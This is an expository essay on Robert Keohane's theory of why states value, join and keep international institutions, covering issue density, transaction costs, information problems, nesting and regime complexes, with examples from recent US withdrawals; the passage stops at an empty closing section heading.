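# Conditions under which states value and join international institutions

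## What international institutions are and what the claim says

International institutions are lasting sets of rules that states accept for their conduct in a field such as trade, nuclear weapons or infectious disease. Many states accept such rules, although no government above them can make them do so. The United Nations has 193 member states, and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty behind the yearly climate negotiations, has 198 parties. Yet the strongest states stay out of some institutions and leave others. On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order suspending American support for 66 international bodies, including the climate convention (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. will exit dozens of international organizations*, 2026). In September his government gave notice that it was also leaving the Group of States against Corruption, a European watchdog that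 the United States had taken part in since 2000. According to Lee (2026), in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, only Russia and Belarus had left it before.

The United States' retreat was selective. American officials said they would keep investing in bodies that set standards and where the United States competes with China, such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Maritime Organization, according to the Bulgarian news agency Novinite's *Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Organizations*. We therefore need to explain both why a state with no authority above it binds itself at all and why it does so in one field but refuses in another.

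The American political scientist Robert Keohane developed an influential answer in his article *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) and his book *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that even purely self-interested states come to value institutions when their affairs are closely linked and when they can build on existing institutions.

### Institutions, regimes, organizations and treaties

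Keohane (1988), in *International Institutions*, defined institutions as "persistent and connected sets of rules", formal or informal, that give actors roles, limit what they do and shape what they expect of one another. This definition would cover marriage as well as diplomacy and sovereignty, so Keohane narrowed it by excluding mere categories of activity. He kept specific institutions, which have a particular place, starting date and history, and deeply rooted practices, especially those tied to sovereignty.

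Much of the older literature uses the word regime instead. The standard definition comes from *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner 1982), which defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which actors' expectations converge in a given field. Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions, and procedures are how members make decisions together. A regime differs from an ad hoc agreement, which settles one matter and leaves no framework behind.

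The nuclear nonproliferation regime shows how these terms relate to two more familiar ones, "treaty" and "organization." Its principle is that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, and its central norm is that members do nothing to help them spread. The regime includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a written agreement that binds its parties under international law, and the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, an organization with a staff, a budget and inspectors. It also includes a group of supplier states that coordinate their export controls without a treaty.

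States can change their rules while keeping the norms behind them. Between 1958 and 1971 the main trading states pegged their exchange rates to one another, and after 1973 they let the rates float, but according to Keohane they still accepted the norm that no state should manipulate its currency for national advantage. Krasner called this kind of change a change within a regime, and used "change of a regime" for cases where states abandon the norms themselves. The distinction matters when interpreting a withdrawal, because a government can leave an organization and still keep its norms, or stay a member and ignore them.

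### How a state joins and leaves a treaty

Signing a treaty is usually the first step toward joining it. Signing shows that a government accepts the text and is considering membership, but it does not yet oblige the state to carry the treaty out. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, the Senate voted it down in 1999, and the country has never become a party.

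Ratification is a signatory state's consent to be bound by a treaty, normally given after some approval at home. The United States ratified the climate convention in 1992, after the Senate gave the two-thirds consent that the American constitution requires. A state that joins later does so by accession, often on terms that the existing members set. China acceded to the World Trade Organization in 2001 after some fifteen years of bargaining.

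A joining state may also enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes one provision for that state. When the United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, it entered a reservation that required its consent before any case could be brought against it under the convention at the International Court of Justice.

Withdrawal usually requires little more than giving notice and waiting. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in June 2002, six months after announcing that it would. Domestic law can be a harder obstacle. After the US order of January 2026 to withdraw from 66 international bodies, the Kenyan news site Pulse reported in its *Full List* of those bodies that legal scholars disagreed over whether a president can end membership of a Senate-approved treaty by executive order.

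### Anarchy and the prisoner's dilemma

A state can leave an international institution because no government stands above states, a condition political scientists call anarchy. A state that is cheated or attacked has no police to call and must rely on itself and its friends. Realists, who put power and security at the centre of international politics, infer from this that cooperation will be rare and fragile. Keohane deliberately adopted their starting assumptions, treating states as rational egoists, and set out to show that Realist pessimism does not follow from them.

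His argument depends on distinguishing cooperation from harmony. In harmony, the policies each state chooses in its own interest happen to suit everyone, so nobody has to adjust. In cooperation, governments change policies that conflict, or would conflict, to accommodate one another. Shared interests alone therefore do not produce cooperation, and the prisoner's dilemma is the usual way to show why.

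In Keohane's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor questions two accomplices separately. If neither confesses, each serves thirty days. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves five years. Confessing brings a shorter sentence whatever the partner does, so two rational prisoners both confess and serve a year each, even though each would have served only thirty days if neither had confessed.

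Of the four payoffs, temptation is what a player gets by cheating a partner who cooperates, reward is what each gets when both cooperate, punishment is what each gets when both cheat, and the sucker's payoff is what a player gets by cooperating with a partner who cheats. A prisoner's dilemma exists when these rank in that order from highest to lowest, for instance as 4, 3, 2 and 1. The usual definition also requires the reward to exceed the average of temptation and the sucker's payoff (here 3 against 2.5), so that the players cannot do as well by taking turns cheating each other. Two states that fish the same sea are in this position if each would most like to fish freely while the other holds back, and would least like to hold back alone. Both prefer joint restraint to an empty sea, but neither will hold back without some assurance that the other will too.

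In a prisoner's dilemma, selfish strangers who meet only once will both cheat. If the same players meet repeatedly and care about later rounds, a cheat can expect retaliation, and cooperation can become the selfish choice. Existing ties between the players can have the same effect without repeated meetings. In Keohane's example, the two prisoners belong to the Mafia and can expect to be killed if they confess. Each is then better off staying silent whatever the other does, even though both are as selfish as before. No treaty body can threaten a great power in that way, but the example shows that for egoists to cooperate, an institution must change what each expects to get from cheating.

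### Hegemonic stability theory and its gaps

When Keohane wrote, the leading explanation of how institutions arise was the theory of hegemonic stability. According to the theory, strong institutions appear when power is concentrated in a hegemon, a state so dominant that it can make and enforce the rules, and collapse when power disperses. The argument is that an orderly trading or monetary system benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing to it, so most states will wait for another state to provide it. A very large state gains enough from the system to make providing it worthwhile. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger concluded from the depression of the 1930s that a stable world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

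The theory fits the founding of the main economic institutions after 1945 under American leadership, and Keohane did not deny this. But his 1982 article lists three things the theory fails to explain.

One objection is that the institutions built under American dominance did not promptly fall apart when that dominance eroded during the 1970s. Another is that institutions within a single field last for different lengths of time, although the distribution of power behind them is the same. In the monetary field, for example, the system of pegged exchange rates broke down in the early 1970s, but the International Monetary Fund carried on. The theory also does not explain why institutions were much more extensive in the late twentieth century than in the late nineteenth, when Britain supposedly led. This last objection is the weakest because, as Keohane acknowledged in a note, scholars had begun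 to question whether Britain was a hegemon in any meaningful sense. If it was not, the scarcity of institutions at that time is what the theory predicts.

Keohane criticized the theory for dealing only with supply. It explains who can provide institutions but assumes that states want them.

### The claim

Keohane's own account concerns the demand for institutions. It requires enough common or complementary interest for an agreement to leave every essential member better off than it would be without one. Where that condition is met, demand rises with issue density, his term for the number and importance of the issues that arise within one field. In a dense field, agreements made one at a time interfere with one another, so a common set of rules becomes worth the effort of creating. Keohane wrote that regimes "rarely emerge from chaos" and "are built on one another", because existing institutions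 leave some mutual confidence that makes new ones easier to create.

Keohane's claim is about the demand for institutions, not their supply. He conceded that issue density can also make an institution harder to negotiate, as the many linked issues did in the Law of the Sea talks of the 1970s. He also did not hold that institutions are good for the world, since a cartel is an institution too and harms outsiders. His evidence came mainly from economic relations among the advanced market economies, so extending the claim to arms or health needs its own support. He offered the theory as an account of typical behaviour, which "will not accurately predict the decisions of all actors", so a single exit or accession, however dramatic, does not settle whether it is right.

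A more serious limit concerns domestic politics. Keohane took the desire for agreements as given, and said explicitly that his theory cannot account for the difference between American "internationalists", who like international organizations, and "isolationists" and "nationalists", who do not. World trade and the world's climate did not become less interdependent from one American administration to the next, so policy reversals between administrations must have some other cause. The theory either does not explain these reversals or explains them as the result of a new government seeing its interests differently, which would fit any reversal.

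### Valuing, joining and complying

The claim is mainly about what states value, which is separate from whether they join an institution and whether they keep its rules. States often do one or two of these without the rest. The United States, for example, has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it valued the convention's rules on navigation, and the Reagan administration announced in 1983 that it would follow them.

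Governments show that they value an institution by devoting money, staff and political effort to it, and by defending it when it weakens. If Keohane is right, this effort should be greatest in dense fields and should outlast the power of the state that founded the institution. If he is wrong, it should rise and fall with the balance of power or the party in office, however dense the field. Funding is a useful sign because it can change while membership stays the same. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson 2026) found that the American budget for fiscal 2025 gave the Great Lakes Fishery Commission, which fights parasitic lampreys in waters shared with Canada, about as much as before, while many other international bodies lost funding. This fits Keohane's claim, since neither country can keep lampreys out of a lake by itself, but one small commission is limited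 evidence.

Keohane argues that states join institutions when they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, and that they can always leave. If he is right, states should join most readily where issues are dense and related institutions already exist, and leave mostly where they lose little or can get the same benefits elsewhere. It would count against him if entries and exits were unrelated to density, or if powerful states tended to abandon the densest fields first.

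Weak states sometimes join institutions because stronger ones have made the alternatives worse. During and just after the Second World War, the United States held down British financial reserves, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for the postwar economy. An accession therefore shows only that membership was better than the remaining options. Governments can also easily cite costs and benefits to justify a decision. The Trump administration defended its January 2026 withdrawals by calling the organizations "irrelevant to or in conflict with our interests", in a statement quoted in The Media Line's *US State Department Announces Withdrawal From 66 International Organizations*. This reasoning fits Keohane's rule, but any government could say the same of any exit. A fair test has to establish what a state stood to gain or lose without inferring it from the decision to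 stay or leave.

Keohane treated compliance as a separate puzzle and asked why a self-interested state would ever obey a rule that goes against its interest on the issue at hand. His answer is that breaking a rule on one issue damages a state's dealings on others, and that a flawed institution may still be better than anything that could replace it. This implies that governments in fields with many linked issues will sometimes follow rules that go against their immediate interest, as the United States did for several years before it broke the postwar monetary arrangements on 15 August 1971. If he is wrong, governments should stop complying as soon as a rule goes against that interest. Compliance that requires no change in behavior is not evidence for or against his view.

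The British scholar Susan Strange made the sharpest rival prediction. According to Krasner, she held that these arrangements are easily upset when bargaining power or perceived national interests shift among the states that negotiated them. Keohane, by contrast, expects institutions to last for a time after such a shift, so the historical record can be used to test the two predictions.

The record of the major powers matters most. These are the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and India, along with the European Union where it acts as one party. They have the best chance of managing alone, so their membership is harder to explain by pressure or lack of choice. Their participation also determines whether an institution can achieve much. Keohane observed that weak states may be the most eager to join a scheme for sharing research, because they have much to gain and little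 to give, but that the scheme fails without the strong states.

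## How dense interdependence creates a demand for institutions

When the United States, Japan and the European Community negotiated over a particular tariff in the 1970s, they worked within the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade agreement before the World Trade Organization. Political scientists use the term nesting for a specific agreement that is made within a wider institution and follows its rules. Keohane found it puzzling that governments that want lower tariffs would put time and concessions into negotiating a framework of rules first, instead of simply negotiating the tariffs one product at a time.

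In *After Hegemony*, Keohane began with two cases in which no government would build institutions. In the first, governments want no agreements. In the second, agreements cost nothing to make, so governments can settle each problem as it arises. The second case implies that if institutions cost nothing to build, there would be little point in building them, because agreements would then cost nothing either. The demand for institutions must therefore come from the obstacles that make agreements costly, and Keohane turned to the economist Ronald Coase for a list of them.

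### The soot and the laundry

Coase argued in 1960 that people who harm one another through the side effects of their actions can often bargain their way to an efficient result without government orders. Keohane illustrates this with a paint factory whose soot settles on the washing in a laundry's yard. The laundry could enclose its yard and install indoor dryers for $20,000, and it would do so if it had no other choice, because the soot does more damage than that. But the factory could stop the soot for $10,000, which is the cheapest solution for the two businesses together.

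If the law makes the polluter liable, the factory spends $10,000 on equipment to avoid a $20,000 court judgment. If the factory instead has a right to pollute, the laundry can offer it, say, $15,000 to install the equipment, which leaves the factory $5,000 ahead and saves the laundry $5,000. The soot stops either way, but the law determines who pays, which matters a great deal to the two owners.

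Sovereignty works like the second rule, because a state harmed by its neighbour's conduct must either put up with it or offer something to make it stop. On a simple reading of Coase, states should therefore bargain away every harm worth removing, and any remaining conflict must reflect truly opposed interests, which would leave little for international institutions to do.

Keohane rejected this reading because Coase's result requires a clear legal framework for liability, perfect information, and costless bargaining, and world politics meets none of these conditions. He therefore inverted the theorem to identify what institutions might be good for. They are useful to states because liability is unclear and both information and bargaining are costly.

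He expected institutions to help least with liability, since any state can overturn a legal arrangement that no higher authority enforces. He compared institutions to the tacit understandings among a few large firms in the same market. No court will enforce these understandings, but they let each firm predict what the others will do, and a firm that breaks them faces some consequences.

Making bargaining easier does not always help, because with three or more parties, every coalition may be open to a better offer. Suppose three states have 100 units to divide, and any two of them can impose a division. If A and B take 50 each, C can offer A 60 and keep 40. B, left with nothing, can then offer C an even split, which leaves A looking for a partner. Game theorists say that such a game has an empty core, and if nothing hinders bargaining, it need never end. Keohane concluded that institutions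 should make some bargains easier and others harder. GATT did both by giving governments a standing forum for negotiating tariff cuts, while banning most discriminatory trade deals and letting the injured parties retaliate against them.

### When a framework costs less than separate agreements

Keohane expected states to build an institution only where separate, ad hoc agreements would cost more than setting up a framework and making the same agreements within it.

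Issue density changes the result of this comparison because a government in a dense field cannot settle one issue without considering the others. A country may be able to cut its industrial tariffs without damage only if others cut their agricultural ones. Its warships' right to pass through a strait may depend on a wider decision about how far territorial waters extend. The appeal of selling food to one country may depend on which other food contracts are under negotiation at the time.

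Keohane gave no numbers for this comparison, so the ones here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose each agreement takes 2 units of effort to negotiate. Without a framework, negotiators must also reconcile each agreement with every other, which takes 1 unit per pair. Since *n* issues form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, separate agreements take 2*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 units in all. With a framework, negotiators first write common rules, which takes 30 units. They then compare each agreement only with those rules, which takes little enough effort to ignore here. The total is then 30 + 2*n*.

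| Number of issues | Cost of separate agreements | Cost with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 36 |
| 8 | 44 | 46 |
| 9 | 54 | 48 |
| 20 | 230 | 70 |

At eight issues, separate agreements still take slightly less effort than a framework. A ninth separate agreement adds 10 units of effort, 2 to negotiate it and 8 to reconcile it with the existing eight, while adding the issue to a framework takes only 2. The gap widens quickly with each further issue. This is what Keohane meant by increasing returns to scale, and why he expected dense fields to produce more extensive institutions as well as more demand for them.

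The result depends more on the links between issues than on their number. If only half the pairs in the example affect each other, the framework is not worth setting up until there are twelve issues. If one pair in ten does, the threshold is twenty-six, and if none do, no number of issues would be enough. The result also depends on the effort of setting up the framework. If an older institution supplied enough of the rules to halve that effort, seven issues would be enough.

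Dense interdependence explains why states would want a framework that saves them effort as a group, but the framework may still not appear, because somebody has to organize it. Keohane assumed that a government will do so only if it expects to gain more for itself than it puts in. In the nine-issue case, the framework saves 36 units of reconciling work but requires 30 units of effort. If six states share the saving equally, each gains 6, so none of them will put in the 30 alone. A single very large state might, which makes the theory of hegemonic stability relevant again.

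### Linkage and side-payments

In Coase's example, the laundry pays the factory in cash. Governments more often compensate one another with concessions, giving way on one issue in return for help on another. Economists call such a concession a side-payment, and tying the two issues together is called linkage. Favours between governments have no market price, so someone has to work out, for example, how much access to a fishing ground is worth in airline landing rights.

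The greater difficulty may be domestic. Suppose a government could win those landing rights by allowing more fish imports. The deal would benefit its transport ministry at the expense of its fisheries ministry. Keohane argued that the losing ministry is unlikely to accept the deal merely because another part of the government says the national interest requires it.

An institution that covers a group of related issues eases this problem, because governments tend to organize their ministries along the same lines as international negotiations. Officials at trade talks often have authority over both what their country gives up and what it gets, so one department can weigh the two. Keohane noted extensive bargaining over side-payments in the GATT negotiations. He also applied the idea to the European Community, where governments expected cooperation to spread into new fields and so had more to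 offer one another.

The same arrangement makes deals between fields harder. A government might accept a worse result on tariffs in exchange for a loan, but GATT and the International Monetary Fund had different members and procedures, and different ministries dealt with them. An institution therefore helps only if its boundaries roughly match the important links between issues. If they do not, the institution can obstruct the bargains that dense interdependence makes attractive.

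Even within one field, governments may not have time to put together a package that leaves everyone better off. In a currency crisis, for example, a country may need a loan within days and have nothing to offer in return. Keohane argued that institutions get around this problem through a norm he called generalized commitment: members help those in need now and assume that others will help them later. This norm is hard to reconcile with the egoists in his theory, since following it means acting without calculating what they will get back. He argued that each government accepts the norm because it wants the others to follow it. This accounts for why they would all endorse the norm, but it is a less convincing explanation of why a government would follow it when another member needs help.

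### Three problems of information

Keohane regarded information as the most important service that institutions provide. How much of it states need depends on whether they face a problem of coordination or collaboration, a distinction Stein (1982) drew in *Coordination and collaboration*. Coordination largely enforces itself. Drivers at a crossroads want to avoid a collision, so once they all accept a convention about who goes first, anyone who ignores it puts himself in immediate danger. In collaboration problems, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by cheating while the other keeps its word, so the parties need some way to watch for cheating and secure compliance.

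Keohane took three information problems from the economics of markets and insurance. They arise mainly where the parties' interests partly conflict.

In the first, one party knows more than the other. The economist George Akerlof described this problem of asymmetric information in the market for used cars. Suppose a sound car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a defective one $4,000, half the cars on sale are defective, and only the sellers can tell which. A cautious buyer will offer no more than $7,000. If the owner of a sound car wants at least $8,000, he will keep it, and a sale that would have suited both does not take place.

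Governments have similar trouble judging one another's promises. They can often find out a partner's resources and formal negotiating position, but it is much harder to know how strongly its officials support an agreement or whether they would stick to it in bad times. An institution helps by setting standards that members can use to judge one another's past conduct. It may also have a secretariat that gives all members the same information, and it brings working-level officials together often enough for them to learn how their counterparts think. According to Keohane, officials in some fields came to see other governments' supposedly confidential documents.

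Secrecy makes a government's promises less credible. American officials often complained that leaks put their government at a disadvantage. Keohane replied that leaks and public quarrels let foreign governments judge how firmly Washington supports an agreement, while they have to discount a promise from a government whose workings they cannot observe. He conceded that an open government may also reveal that its leaders cannot deliver on their promises. More talk does not always provide better information, either, and he quoted Susan Strange's complaint that governments in the 1970s exchanged soft words in trade organizations while acting on their own.

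The second problem, moral hazard, arises when an agreement encourages the conduct it is supposed to guard against. People with property insurance, for example, may take less care of their property. In Keohane's international example, the US Federal Reserve could hardly let Bank of America or Citibank fail, so these banks had reason to make risky loans. A government that can count on its allies' oil in an emergency likewise has less reason to build up its own reserves. The remedy is monitoring, because members who can see how much oil each of them holds can object to low reserves before an emergency comes.

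The third is the irresponsible partner, a government that makes commitments it may be unable to keep. It may sincerely expect to keep them as long as conditions stay good. Such partners tend to volunteer, because the governments most eager for a cooperative scheme are often those that expect to take out more than they put in. In the same way, people at high risk of a heart attack are keener than others to buy life insurance.

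Keohane's remedy for irresponsibility is to link issues, so that a government that fails to meet one commitment suffers on others. This should deter a government that could keep its word but would rather not. It helps much less with a government that lacks the means, because the threat of further losses will not provide the money or oil it needs. Better information before that government joins would be more useful.

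Institutions do not always overcome these problems. The International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up after the 1973 oil crisis, ran a joint energy research programme. Keohane cited a 1979 study by Davis Bobrow and Robert Kudrle, who concluded that commercial interests and other national rivalries had apparently blocked extensive cooperation on this research. The agency could provide a forum, but its members still had reasons to keep valuable research to themselves.

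Stein also found a gap in Keohane's theory, which takes the demand for agreements as given and then asks what institutions add. But sometimes a lack of information may be the whole problem. Two governments might each be glad to show restraint and need only some assurance that the other felt the same way. Stein could not tell from Keohane's account whether a body that only provided this assurance would count as an institution, or whether the need for information could create a demand for agreement where there had been none. The objection is fair, though it exposes an omission more than an error. It suggests that states may have reason to value a body that only collects and shares information, without setting rules about what they must do.

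### Control and insurance

Joining an institution also carries risks, because its members come to depend on one another's future decisions. Keohane gave the example of a state that stimulates its economy as part of a joint plan for growth. If the other states do not follow, it may run a larger trade deficit than it wanted. A government therefore has to compare the risks of joining with the risks of staying outside.

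Most institutions try to control events by regulating what members do. When controlling the source of a danger is impractical, states may settle for sharing the losses. The International Energy Agency's members could not prevent oil-producing countries from imposing an embargo, so they agreed to share their supplies if one came. Such an arrangement makes sense only when a disaster is likely to hit some members harder than others, because if it hits all of them equally at the same time, none will have anything to spare.

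Keohane expected such insurance arrangements to become more common as American dominance declined, but his evidence was thin. Besides the oil scheme, he cited a European fund that compensated 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries for falls in their export earnings. He admitted that this was not mutual insurance, because one side gave all the guarantees. His other example was a fund for countries in financial difficulty, which the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development agreed on in 1975 but never put into effect. The distinction is still useful because it shows that density alone does not determine what kind of institution states will want.

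### How well the argument stands up

To use density to explain institutions, researchers need to measure it without looking at the institutions. Keohane admitted that this is hard because nobody can say precisely where a field begins and ends. He thought researchers could at least define one field, keep that definition constant, and track the field's density over time.

Keohane's own definition of a field makes the difficulty worse. In *After Hegemony*, he defined a field as a set of issues that governments in fact negotiate together and assign to the same, or closely coordinated, bureaucracies. On this definition there was no oceans field in the 1930s, because governments handled fishing, shipping and the seabed separately. Similarly, in the early 1960s governments had an international agreement on cotton textiles but treated trade in synthetic fibres as a separate matter. But governments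 often negotiate issues together because an institution already groups them, so a researcher who counts the issues in such a field and finds it dense may only be measuring the institution's agenda. A better test would look for links that exist whether or not anyone negotiates about them. It could check, for example, whether a quota on cotton cloth leads importers to buy synthetic cloth instead.

Density can also raise the cost of creating an institution, as it did in the Law of the Sea talks. The invented figures above omit this effect because they fix the set-up cost at 30 units. Suppose instead that negotiators have to reconcile every pair of issues before they can finish the rules. The set-up cost then becomes *n*(*n* − 1)/2, and the framework costs the same as separate agreements, however many issues there are. It would be worth creating only if states later used its rules for new issues.

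Keohane was right to concede that dense interdependence can hold back the supply of institutions, but the concession makes his theory harder to test. When a densely interdependent field has no institution, defenders of the theory can always say that states wanted one but could not build it. They then need separate evidence that states wanted one, such as serious proposals, years of negotiation, or money spent on the attempt.

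Keohane argues that states have institutions because they make agreements easier to reach. The most basic objection is that functional explanations like this one, which explain institutions by their effects, easily turn into stories made up after the fact. Almost any institution that has lasted does something useful for somebody, and a clever observer can usually present that use as the reason it exists. Keohane gave the example of private property. It helps people coordinate their behaviour under capitalism, but people may still have invented it to exploit others, as Marx and Rousseau believed. A useful institution may also have arisen by accident, and a different one might have served just as well.

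In his 1982 article, Keohane cautioned that describing what an institution does is not the same as explaining why it exists. Two years later he defended his approach more fully, arguing that an effect can explain its own cause through either selection or rational anticipation. Selection is how useless mutations die out and badly run firms go bankrupt, but it does not work for international politics because states rarely disappear. Keohane relied instead on rational anticipation, in which founders foresee what an institution will do and create it for that reason.

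This reply answers the logical part of the charge, because a government can build an institution for the benefits it expects, just as a company drills for oil because it expects a profit. The reply also makes the argument a historical claim that evidence can contradict. If records show that the founders expected something quite different, the explanation fails, even if the institution later proved useful.

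Keohane acknowledged that governments join institutions without knowing what membership will require of them. Members of the International Energy Agency could not tell how much oil they might have to give up. He also wrote that no serious recent study had found governments to be purely rational. Rough foresight may be enough for the defence to hold where the advantage is large, since nobody needs exact figures to choose between costs of 230 and 70. But a small misjudgment would reverse a choice between 44 and 46, so the theory should work best in very dense fields and be of little use in borderline ones.

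Evidence that the founders anticipated an institution's effects also does not show which effects they cared about. Keohane suggested that governments set up the energy agency because they expected it to protect their oil supplies and strengthen alliances centred on the United States. The second motive has little to do with easier bargaining, and a Realist could easily accept it. Supporting Keohane's explanation in particular would require evidence that governments wanted a framework because separate agreements had become too difficult to negotiate or too uncertain.

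It also matters whose expectations the record contains. In *Theories of international regimes*, a review of the first decade of this research, Haggard and Simmons (1987) judged the neglect of domestic politics to be its main shortcoming. Keohane is inconsistent on this point. He treats each government as a single actor when he compares the costs of agreements, but his account of side-payments depends on ministries that want different things. A finance ministry may support an institution because it expects easier negotiations, while the foreign ministry supports it to please an ally. A memorandum from one ministry is good evidence of what that ministry expected, but it does not establish why the government as a whole agreed.

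## How existing institutions affect the making of new ones

Keohane thought that new institutions usually grow out of older ones, that existing institutions make new ones easier to create, and that states tend to keep the institutions they have. For example, when governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, they needed inspectors to check that members without nuclear weapons were not building any. They did not have to create an inspectorate because they could give the job to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957.

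### What an older institution contributes

Keohane said little about how old institutions create the mutual confidence that helps new ones, but his account of information supplies a mechanism. Governments learn how reliable their partners are in one institution, and can use that knowledge when they consider an agreement on something new. An accurate record of broken promises would make them more cautious, so old institutions should create confidence only where members have mostly kept the rules.

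An older institution can also supply rules, staff and a place to meet, all of which reduce the effort of setting up a new framework. In the previous section's invented example, a framework took less effort than separate agreements once there were nine issues. If negotiators can borrow enough from an older body to cut the set-up effort from 30 units to 12, six issues are enough, because the framework then takes 24 units and separate agreements take 27. Two equally dense fields may therefore differ in whether they get a new institution, because only one had an older institution to build on.

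When an institution takes less effort to set up, it is also easier to find states willing to do the work. In the nine-issue case, where each of six states saves 6 units, all six must share a set-up effort of 30 units because five would only break even. If the set-up takes only 12 units, any three can do it and come out ahead, even if the others contribute nothing. By reducing the set-up effort, an older institution can partly replace the dominant state that hegemonic stability theory considers necessary.

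States borrow most from an existing institution when they nest a new agreement inside it. The parties to the 2015 Paris Agreement, for example, placed it under the 1992 climate convention and use the convention's secretariat. They also inherited a weakness, because the convention's members had never agreed on a general voting rule, so the Paris parties make most decisions by consensus among nearly 200 states. Nesting also links withdrawals, since a state that leaves the convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement.

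Keohane described international agreements as nested in several layers. Governments made tariff agreements within GATT, which was part of a wider set of linked arrangements among the advanced market economies that also covered money, energy, investment and aid. These arrangements were in turn related to the same countries' military ties. A government that wanted to change one arrangement had to consider the effect on the others, which made each harder to abandon. But a quarrel over the wider arrangements could also damage an agreement that was working well.

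### Why keeping an institution costs less than founding one

Founding an institution takes money and effort, most of which states spend only once. Keohane used the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's idea of a sunk cost, a past expense that left a permanently useful resource. Members cannot recover what they spent, so it should not affect a rational decision today. But the institution still works, and replacing it would take new money and effort. Members may therefore keep an institution even when all of them would prefer somewhat different rules.

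The invented example can show how large this effect might be. Suppose a framework takes 30 units to set up and 4 to maintain. States without one will create it only if it saves them more than 34 units of reconciling work, which requires at least nine issues. States that already have one will keep it if it saves them more than 4 units, which requires only four issues. With four to eight issues, then, states will keep a framework that they would not create.

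Keohane found the same pattern in the economist Oliver Williamson's model of cooperation among a few large firms. The model has two stable states, one with much communication and cooperation and one with little. Conditions must improve a great deal before firms move to the more cooperative state, but they then stay in it even if conditions worsen somewhat. Keohane used this reasoning to explain why the main trade and monetary organizations outlived the American dominance under which they arose.

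Keohane also argued that an institution can become more valuable with use, as its members' officials get to know one another better. In the abstract of his 1982 article, he wrote that institutions that provide good information "create demand for their own continuance", even if the conditions that produced them disappear. This is plausible, but it makes the first half of his claim harder to test. Governments that strongly support an old institution may do so because the field is dense or because they have grown used to working through it.

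### When states make do with what they have

If institutions are easier to keep than to found, existing ones may also prevent new ones. Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal developed this idea in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013). They assumed that governments, having limited time and knowledge, settle for a solution that is good enough. A government first uses the institution that already handles the problem. If the results are unacceptable, it selects another existing institution. If none will do, it tries to change one, and it creates a new one only as a last resort. Each step is generally harder than the one before and has less predictable results. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) quotes the three scholars as writing that states stay with the "devil they know" as long as it produces tolerable results.

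Keohane also expected states to modify old institutions before replacing them. The theory of institutional choice gives a different reason to expect few new ones. A mediocre institution may reduce the demand for a better one. Suppose an old body already saves 24 of the 36 units of reconciling work in the nine-issue example. A framework designed for the field would save the other 12, but if setting it up also takes 12, the states gain nothing by creating it. So when no new institution appears in a dense field, states may have no use for one, may be unable to agree on one, or may be getting by with an older one.

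### Overlapping institutions

The choice becomes more complicated when several institutions already cover the same field. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Kal Raustiala and David Victor studied the rules on who may own and use plant genetic material. In 1983, members of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization declared this material a common heritage that should be freely available. The biodiversity convention of 1992 recognized each state's sovereign rights over the genetic resources in its territory. Two years later, new world trade rules required members to protect new plant varieties through patents or another system of property rights.

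Raustiala and Victor used the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Negotiators in one body had to work around rules that other bodies had already made. Where these rules conflicted, governments often adopted vague language and put off dealing with the conflict until they implemented the agreements.

Overlap also allows forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to the institution where it expects the best result. In the 1980s the United States and other industrial countries wanted stronger protection for patents and copyrights. They had made little progress in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where developing countries held a majority, so they took the issue to the GATT talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return. Developing countries later pressed their own views on patents in bodies dealing with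 health and biodiversity.

Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), argued that overlap between institutions makes it less clear which rules a state has to follow. Overlap can favour powerful states, which have the lawyers and diplomats to work in many bodies at once, but it also gives weaker states more places to raise an issue. They did not think it consistently benefits either group.

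Regime complexes partly fit Keohane's claim, because they tend to form in dense fields where states have already built many institutions. But they save states less work than he expected from a common framework, because somebody has to reconcile the overlapping institutions, and nine institutions form 36 pairs, just as nine separate issues do. An additional institution may therefore make cooperation harder. It also gives members another place to go when they dislike a decision, so each body has less influence over them.

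### Informal agreements and organizations

Governments can also cooperate without a treaty. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), Charles Lipson argued that they may do so to avoid a visible pledge, bypass ratification at home, keep the freedom to renegotiate, or reach agreement quickly. Several of these reasons applied in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev settled it within days by exchanging messages, and the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey was secret. A treaty would have taken too long and made the promise public. But because the promise was secret, the Soviet Union could not publicly accuse the Americans of breaking it without revealing the deal.

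Informal cooperation can also last. Felicity Vabulas and Snidal, in *Organization without delegation* (2013), described informal intergovernmental organizations, such as the G7 and G20 groups of large economies. Their members share a purpose and meet regularly, but without a founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Such bodies are quick and cheap to set up, and governments keep control of them, but they have no staff of their own to collect information or check whether members keep their promises.

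The G20 shows how informal bodies can make up for this by relying on formal ones. When the financial crisis worsened in 2008, heads of government began meeting in the G20, which their finance ministers had used since 1999. In April 2009 they agreed to triple the lending resources of the International Monetary Fund to $750 billion, and left the lending and the monitoring of borrowers to the Fund. This supports Keohane's view that states build on existing institutions. In a field that already has many institutions, states may therefore begin a great deal of new cooperation without a new treaty or organization, so counting treaties would understate the demand for cooperation.

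### How long organizations survive

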